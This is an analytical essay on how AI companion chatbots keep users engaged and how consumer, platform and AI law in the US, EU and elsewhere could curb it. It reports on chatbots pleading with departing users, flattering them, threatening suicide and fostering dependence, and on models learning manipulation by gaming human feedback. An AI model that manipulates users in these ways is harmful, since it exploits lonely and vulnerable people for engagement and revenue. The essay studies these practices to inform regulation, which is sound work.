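In the largest trial of chatbot use and wellbeing described here, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

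People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The difference between the two voices, about 36 seconds a day, is the fairer comparison because speaking takes a different amount of time from typing and reading.

At equal amounts of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. This is evidence that a more human chatbot isn't always worse for its users. The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot more, particularly with the neutral voice. People in the trial who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

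These comparisons hold the amount of use constant, so they leave out any effect a design has by increasing use. A livelier voice may be harmless minute for minute and still do harm if it leads people to talk for much longer.

The trial doesn't establish that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and were more dependent on it, which is the result critics are most likely to cite. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, not the amount of use. Although they adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, a person who went through a breakup in the second week might become lonelier and chat more as a result.

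Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, as did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the weather could explain either change. The average participant spent only about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the four weeks, and 72% had never used a companion app. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a few minutes a day does most people little harm, but much weaker evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion app.

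### Benefits and the cost of removing the hooks

Companions can also help people. De Freitas and other colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that companions reduce loneliness, and their research suggests this is because people feel heard. Data from this line of research cover 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is long enough to show relief, but not to show whether it lasts or whether people stop looking for company elsewhere.

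A randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and Hiniker, found that for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. A companion can make someone feel less lonely and also less inclined to call a friend. Whether that is harmful depends on the person, since someone with no friends to call has less human contact to give up.

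None of this suggests that the benefits depend on manipulation. Apps use the farewell tactics only after someone has decided to leave, when the companion has already provided whatever comfort it can. Flourish said goodbye politely all 200 times, and in the second farewell experiment a teaser didn't make people expect to enjoy the conversation more. An app could probably drop its manipulative farewells without making its users lonelier.

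Flattery is harder to remove, because the approval that makes people less willing to apologise may also be part of what makes them feel heard. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that they were right. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether users would like such a chatbot as much as one that takes their side.

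## Whether law can separate manipulation from persuasion

Consumer law avoids much of the uncertainty about why chatbots manipulate people. A companion chatbot might plead with a departing user because of revenue, training or the imitation of fiction, but on the consumer-law view, an authority doesn't need to know which. It can look at the design and its effect on people, and stop the practice if the effect is bad enough. This makes sense because a subscriber who can't find the cancel button loses the same money whether a manager hid it deliberately or a designer was careless. It also makes enforcement practical, because intent is hard to prove.

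Manipulation and honest persuasion both change behaviour, so an authority has to judge the means as well as the effect to tell them apart. Suppose a company tests two replies to people who are about to cancel a subscription. One offers a month at half price and the other begs them to stay. Both cut monthly cancellations from 10% to 9%, but only the begging exploits a weakness. Existing laws mostly judge the means indirectly, through tests for false statements, pressure or harm.

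### The US tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who behaves reasonably. If the company targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
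3. The false impression is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Unfairness is a separate test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to many people can be substantial. Emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, though a risk to health can be.

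### The EU tests

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements and omissions, much as US law does. It also bans "aggressive" practices, which come closer to manipulation. An authority must show that a business used harassment, coercion or undue influence, and that this significantly impaired, or was likely to significantly impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice. It must also show that this was likely to lead to a "transactional decision" the consumer would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision.

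The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so the directive can apply even when a user buys nothing. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. This helps authorities because a company can't defend itself simply by saying that a sensible person would have ignored the pressure.

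Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) expressly bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban covers effects as well as purposes. But it applies only to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public, so a private conversation with a model probably falls outside it. It also excludes anything that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, which includes most of what a business does to its customers.

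Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is written for AI and carries the heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has four elements:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
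3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if the company didn't intend it to manipulate people, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. This covers the kind of training described in the third section. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and a court could read the word more literally and require proof of intent. The guidelines also allow persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy, even if it appeals to emotion. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

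### One plea under five tests

Suppose a woman pays $10 a month for a companion chatbot. At 11 p.m. she says goodnight, and it replies, "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely without you." She stays another 20 minutes. A month later, when she starts to cancel her subscription, it pleads again, and she pays for one more month.

| Test | The plea at bedtime | The plea during cancellation |
|---|---|---|
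| FTC deception | Weak, since she probably knows that software doesn't get lonely | Better, because the plea affects a payment, but she still has to believe it |
| FTC unfairness | Fails, since 20 minutes is hardly a substantial injury | Possible if many subscribers pay for a month they didn't want |
| EU ban on aggressive practices | Possible, since staying in the chat can count as a decision | Strongest of the five, since pressure leads straight to a payment |
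| DSA Article 25 | Probably fails, since a private chat is not a platform | Fails for the same reason, and because consumer law already applies |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Fails without significant harm | Fails, since $10 is not significant harm |

The deception test depends on the exact words. "I'll be so lonely" is false, and the FTC could argue that a company that markets to lonely people should expect some of them to believe it. But "Please stay" makes no claim that could be false, and a model may write either sentence.

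If 100,000 subscribers each pay $10 for an unwanted month, they lose $1 million in total, which is a substantial injury under the unfairness test. The company's best defence is that a subscriber could have closed the app. The app's plea to stay works by making it awkward to leave, but US law has mostly treated a merely awkward exit as one that people can reasonably use.

The EU's 2005 directive bans outright telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. An AI companion that begs for its own survival applies the same pressure, but the rule doesn't quite fit because a fictional character has no job. An authority would have to prove undue influence instead. It could argue that a company that has a year of someone's private disclosures has power over them. That seems right, but a court might reserve "power" for relationships like the one between a debt collector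 and a debtor.

The AI Act's ban becomes relevant when the harm is significant, for example if an AI companion keeps a severely depressed user up every night until he loses his job. The ban therefore covers only the worst cases, which may be what legislators wanted from a rule with such large fines.

Some serious cases may still fall outside current legal standards. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT became their teenage son's main source of companionship and reinforced his dependence on it before he died by suicide. Narwane and colleagues use the case to argue that these standards can miss deception in ordinary, helpful-looking conversation. The alleged harm would have built up over months, so a lawyer might struggle to identify any one reply as the manipulative technique.

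### The Amazon Prime settlement

Regulators have had the most success against designs that cost people money and appear on pages everyone sees. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing.

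According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling Amazon Prime took four pages and six clicks and involved fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The name helped the FTC describe the process, but its case did not depend on the name or on any theory of manipulation. The FTC relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule.

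The same law let the FTC seek civil penalties, which it generally can't get for a first violation of the broader ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A regulator who wants money from a company is therefore better off enforcing a narrow rule about cancellation than a general one about fairness.

The case ended with Amazon required to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as signing up. Automatic refunds of up to $51 began in November 2025, and other customers could file claims in 2026. The rule that cancelling must be simple also applies to companion apps, and the FTC could argue that a chatbot's pleas to stay make cancelling less simple. It would have a harder time applying the rule to the plea at bedtime, because the user isn't trying to cancel.

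### The social media trials

Lawyers for young people have tested the broader theory that social media's design injures its users. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

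The jury didn't have to decide whether autoplay is manipulation, because negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent in designing a feature even if the feature doesn't deceive anyone or exploit a weakness. Motive mattered more for the punitive half of the award, because California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

Internal documents are useful for that, and the lawsuits have brought out many embarrassing ones. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) takes its title from an exchange in which Meta staff compared Instagram to a drug. The line may have been a joke, and though it is some evidence of what employees thought about their product, it is almost none about whether a specific feature injured a particular girl.

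In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube appealed in July. Throughout the trial they had argued that the claims encroached on Section 230, the US law that protects companies from liability for what their users post. Chatbot companies probably can't rely on that protection as much, because their own models write the replies.

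Companies have since settled most of the cases that were close to a verdict, though thousands of other lawsuits remain. The next two teenagers chosen for trials settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every defendant (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection on 2 November, when Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, 2026).

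The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to end a federal trial and settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, PBS News, 2026). Meta also agreed to put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026). These changes may matter more to users than the money. But a settlement creates no precedent, so the legal theory still depends largely on one $6 million verdict under appeal.

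In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay far more, $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about their privacy and how it handles hate speech. Meta plans to appeal. The case wasn't about addictive design, but it suggests why lawyers like deception claims. They can ask a jury to compare a company's statements with its conduct, without having to explain what is wrong with a design feature such as an endless feed.

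### TikTok and the duty to assess risk

The European Commission is pursuing TikTok under rules that don't require proof that it manipulated any particular user. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design creates and take effective measures against them. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations could harm its users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It suggested that TikTok turn off infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, including at night (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

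The European Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, about the protection of minors, and again on 6 November. The November findings are about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its global turnover, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. It has not yet fined ByteDance over these findings, because none of them is final.

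A company can fail this test even if nobody agrees on what manipulation is. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok uses what it calls dispersion to break up runs of similar videos that are harmless individually, but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support its conclusion that only a medium risk remains, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. Those removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules.

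However, a company can satisfy a duty to assess risk by improving its report without improving its product. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding design rules for this reason, and the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may include such rules. Articles 34 and 35 also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold most companion apps are unlikely to reach.

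### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida is applying consumer protection law directly to a chatbot. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman and wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

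On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier argues that the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). As of late September, the courts had settled only where to hear the case.

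Florida's consumer protection statute directs judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret federal law, so the federal elements of deception and unfairness matter in this case. If Florida can show that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver, it has a conventional deception claim. It would be much harder to show that ChatGPT's friendly manner is itself unlawful. The injunction is also poorly suited to manipulation, because halting new models would leave the current one as flattering as before. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a playbook whether or not Florida wins.

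### Proving what a personalised system does

In the Prime case and the Australian case against Microsoft, customers saw much the same pages or emails. An AI companion can respond differently to each user, for example by pleading with one to stay and wishing another good night. Authorities can investigate this behavior with test accounts, the company's logs, or its A/B test results.

Investigators can use test accounts without the company's cooperation. If a companion responds to 5% of farewells by pleading with the user to stay, an investigator who says goodbye 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who says goodbye 60 times has a 95% chance. But the investigator may see nothing if the companion pleads only with people who seem lonely, much as Williams and colleagues' model targeted only susceptible users. To detect this, investigators would need accounts with a convincing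 history of loneliness, which take time to build. Narwane and colleagues propose that auditors follow long interactions instead of taking screenshots.

Logs show how often the companion actually pleads, and with whom. They also contain millions of private conversations, so an authority needs the legal power to demand them and a way to protect the people in them. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and documents for its February findings. Outside researchers have less power to obtain such data. Belli notes that the DSA gives them a legal right to some platform data, whereas US companies can withdraw access whenever they like, as Facebook did in 2021 when it suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political ads. For chatbots, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on tests that companies design and run themselves.

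A/B tests are the best evidence of a design's effect because companies assign users at random. For example, a company might test the reply that begs people to stay on 100,000 subscribers and send another 100,000 a plain confirmation. If 9,000 cancel in the first group and 10,000 in the second, the begging reply prevented about 1,000 cancellations. The result also shows that the company knew the reply had this effect.

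The A/B test doesn't show which 1,000 people stayed because of the plea. Any one of the 91,000 who got the plea and stayed has only about a 1% chance of being among them. A regulator acting for everyone can use the test as evidence, but a single subscriber who sues usually has to show that the plea more likely than not changed their own decision, which the test can't establish. This is a good reason to leave small, widespread harms to public authorities, and to expect private lawsuits mostly where one person's injury is severe.

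### The free-speech objection

In the US, a company can argue that the First Amendment protects whatever its chatbot writes. A law against chatbots begging users to stay would punish certain words because of how they affect a listener, which the government normally may not do. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's evidence of harm was mostly correlational. Much of the evidence about chatbots and loneliness is also correlational.

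Deceptive selling is easier to regulate than manipulation because, under *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But a chatbot's plea can exploit a user's guilt without being false, and a bedtime conversation with a chatbot may not count as commercial speech.

Regulators and plaintiffs reply that design is conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned Snap's own design, not users' posts. The ruling was about Section 230, but the lawyers in Los Angeles made the same distinction by focusing on features such as autoplay. In September 2025 the same appeals court left most of California's limits on addictive feeds for children in place but blocked a rule about "like" counts. The Supreme Court has been more cautious. In *Moody v. NetChoice*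 (2024), it treated platforms' choices of which posts to show as expression, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

The closest ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a companion chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

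OpenAI is litigating similar questions in three lawsuits about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

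The line between design and speech is easy to draw for autoplay, because a platform can remove autoplay without changing any videos. It is also fairly easy to draw for message limits and cancellation pages. It is harder to draw for a plea, because the words are the design.

An older case may be a better guide. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old in hospital after a car accident and got her to sign up as a client. The Supreme Court let the state punish him without proof that he had harmed her, because a lawyer soliciting in person can press for an immediate answer, leaving the client no time to compare or reflect. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down a similar ban for accountants, whose prospective clients were experienced business people in their own offices. A companion app that shows pleading messages to a lonely subscriber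 who is cancelling seems closer to *Ohralik*, while one that merely invites a contented user to stay a little longer seems closer to *Edenfield*.

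## What regulation could require and what each measure achieves

General legal tests leave it unclear whether a company's chatbot may plead with a user who is trying to leave. Legislators can write narrower rules about the features people see, what companies must disclose, the data and money behind a product, or how developers train the model. A rule about one of these often doesn't affect the others. For example, a company that has to stop its chatbot from pleading with departing users may still sell them things they don't need.

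### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old directive predates the attention economy, in-app purchases and digital subscriptions. The new law would apply directly in all 27 member states to any business that targets consumers there.

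Article 10 bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it would cover every trader with an online interface, not only platforms. It could therefore reach a companion chatbot's private conversations, which the DSA probably doesn't. A court would first have to accept that a model's replies are part of how the company operates its interface. That seems likely, since the company chooses the model and writes its instructions.

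Because lawyers can argue for years about what counts as manipulation, an annex lists practices that are always unfair. It has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). One is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Others are fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). An authority would only have to show that a company used a listed pattern, not that the pattern changed anyone's behaviour.

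The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law. This matters for chatbots because most known examples are web page tricks, and nobody has yet listed begging by a chatbot. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. Others could object that the power is already too broad. The EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a company could argue that a new outright ban is essential.

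For large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate on its own and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but even the maximum fine may not be enough to deter manipulation. Suppose a companion app earns €100 million a year and pleads with users who say goodbye, which cuts monthly cancellations from 10% to 9%. Without the pleading, it would eventually earn about €90 million a year. The maximum fine of €6 million is less than the roughly €10 million the pleading brings in each year, so an order to stop would matter more to this company than the fine.

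The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, will now negotiate it, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

Industry's main objection is that the EU already has enough law. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all said this in the Commission's public consultation. After the proposal came out, three retail associations asked legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The objection is partly right. The 2005 directive already covers many dark patterns, and *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), argues that addictive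 design may also breach data protection law. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, agrees that existing law often applies, but says dark patterns have spread anyway because regulators must prove each case through a complex assessment. The Amazon Prime settlement supports this point, since the US regulator relied on a narrow rule about subscriptions.

The Act has similarly narrow rules about subscriptions. A free trial could not become a paid plan unless the user actively agreed, and people could cancel online in a few clicks, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). There is good evidence that such rules would change what people pay. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Einav, Klopack and Mahoney found that many customers let their subscriptions lapse when their bank replaced their payment card and they had to decide whether to renew.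 The researchers estimated that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. But Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück University, points out that the proposed rule on trials covers only free ones, so a company could avoid it by charging €1 for a trial.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, whether a company designs them to do so or could reasonably foresee it. It lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Press reports on the draft, summarised in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), describe these interactions as ones in which an AI system simulates a relationship to keep people engaged. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the draft and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children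 online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Companies would have to let adults switch these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that the commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended this decision by saying that many adults like such features, for example streaks for exercise or language learning. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, objects that companies should not leave users to protect themselves. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) also called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

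The right default depends on the feature. Suppose 70,000 of an app's 100,000 users like a feature, 30,000 would rather not have it, and only a third of users ever change a setting.

- If the feature starts on, 20,000 people are stuck with something they don't want.
- If it starts off, about 47,000 people miss something they would enjoy.

Turning the feature off by default is better only if being stuck with it is at least 2.3 times as bad as missing it. That seems doubtful for a language app's streaks but likely for a companion's teasing farewells, since De Freitas and colleagues found that these farewells kept people chatting without making them expect to enjoy it more. The Act would do better to set a default for each feature than to use the same one for all.

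It's also unclear what the off switch would do on a companion app. Turning off the simulated relationship would disable the whole product. A more useful switch would stop the chatbot from sending unprompted messages or objecting when someone leaves, while keeping the other features on.

Evidence from other products suggests that removing a feature or letting users set limits can reduce use. In an experiment by Schaffner and colleagues, Netflix users watched less when autoplay was off, and Allcott and colleagues' tool for setting limits cut phone use by 16%. In both studies, the researchers gave participants the change directly or showed them how to make it, so a switch three menus deep would reduce use much less.

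The Commission estimates that the whole package would prevent up to €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimated running cost to business is €678 million a year. The estimate of prevented harm is plausible, at about €30 per EU resident, but it is a forecast that assumes the rules will work.

### Rules for children and companion chatbots

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban such features for children outright. A ban is easier to justify for children, who are worse than adults at judging when to stop. European Digital Rights objects that practices harmful to everyone should be illegal for everyone, and that child-only rules require more websites to check people's ages. Companies that can't tell which users are children must either check everyone's age or guess.

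Several other governments already have rules in force.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | No manipulative interfaces, and an off switch for addictive features |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | No addictive features for children |
| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | A protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
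| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A similar protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is AI if users might think it human, and break reminders for minors |
| Connecticut's privacy law | Rules on minors in force since October 2024 | Limits on design features that significantly prolong a minor's use |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | No designing for dependence, reminders after two hours, and no obstruction when a user wants to leave |

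The two US chatbot laws mostly address suicide and disclosure, and neither forbids companion chatbots from using emotional appeals to keep users from leaving. An early version of California's SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to hold people's attention, but legislators removed this provision before the bill passed. SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

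China's rules go furthest. They forbid providers from designing services to replace human contact or induce dependence, and they require services to let users leave a conversation when they ask. An inspector can test the exit requirement by trying to end a few dozen conversations, which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot encourages dependence in general. A US version of this requirement would run into the free-speech objection, because it concerns what a chatbot writes.

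Limits on total use have a weaker record. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no sign that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a decline among minors, but the result gives little reason to expect much from limits that minors can avoid by using a parent's account. A rule about one feature depends less on the user's cooperation.

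### Labels and reminders

Legislators like disclosure because it is cheap and leaves people free to choose. The EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. New York requires AI companions to disclose this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. For users the company knows are minors, California requires a reminder every three hours that also suggests taking a break.

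Few people will see the three-hour reminder. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The heaviest users will see it and arguably need it most, but they may take little notice. In 2023 TikTok began to prompt teenagers after an hour of use. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in the company's tests, according to internal documents reported by NPR in 2024.

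Most users already know that their AI companion is software, so reminding them corrects no misunderstanding. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide was frightened even though she knew the companion wasn't real. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could even make lonely people feel worse by pointing out that their only confidant isn't a person. They didn't test this in an experiment, and reminders clearly do help the minority of users who are deceived. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, might have stayed at home if it had told him that it wasn't a person.

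Labels on sponsored advice seem more useful because they give people a fact they couldn't have known, but they did not significantly reduce persuasion in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In an older study of human advisers, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure might also make the people who write a chatbot's system prompt feel licensed to exaggerate, even though the chatbot itself won't.

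The best argument for requiring companies to label every paid suggestion is that it helps journalists and regulators detect deception. Any unlabelled paid suggestion is then evidence of a violation, and they can count how many there are. This makes deception riskier for companies even if most shoppers never read the labels.

### What cookie banners did

Cookie consent notices are the largest experiment with disclosure so far. EU law requires websites to get people's agreement before tracking them, and most responded with a banner. In principle, people would read it and decide whether to agree.

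The design of consent banners has largely determined whether website visitors agree to tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the notice shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Its position, the choices offered and any pre-ticked boxes all changed how people responded. If visitors had to opt in to each use of their data, fewer than 0.1% would have agreed to all third-party tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of the consent notices they examined on popular UK websites met minimal legal requirements. In a small experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

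Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Digital Fairness Act for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that Article 17 will produce another "stupid cookie banner". The comparison is fair because a company that earns money from streaks has as much reason to hide the off switch as a website has to hide the "reject" button. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that people annoyed by banners may blame the law and support weakening it.

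Article 29 of the Act bans any conduct that undermines the new rules, including interface design, and Virkkunen has said that the switch must be very visible. Both would help if regulators enforced them, but cookie rules also banned most of the practices that Nouwens and colleagues found. A safer approach would be a single phone setting that every app has to respect. People would choose once, and no company would design the screen where they refuse its own features.

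### Limits on profiling

Some critics want to regulate how companies earn revenue. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, companies will replace each feature that a regulator bans with another that earns money the same way.

The Digital Fairness Act takes only small steps in this direction. Article 12 would ban ads that a company targets by profiling someone it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. It would also ban profiling with especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers. Neither article requires a company to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, so a company that doesn't check faces less legal risk. A Commission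 official told journalists that personalised advertising to adults remains a "lawful business model".

In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. For chatbots, this is probably the most important omission in the proposal. A company can't target ads using what someone tells a companion chatbot about their depression, because that is health data, but it can probably use the fact that they have just got divorced, can't pay the rent and have nobody to talk to.

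A ban on profiling would make ads less effective. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, found that banner ads lost about 65% of their effect on people's stated intention to buy after EU countries adopted earlier privacy rules. Whether consumers gain from this is less clear. Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) compared products in targeted ads with alternatives from a search and found that the advertised products tended to cost more and come from lower-quality sellers. This is some evidence that people lose little when targeting stops working.

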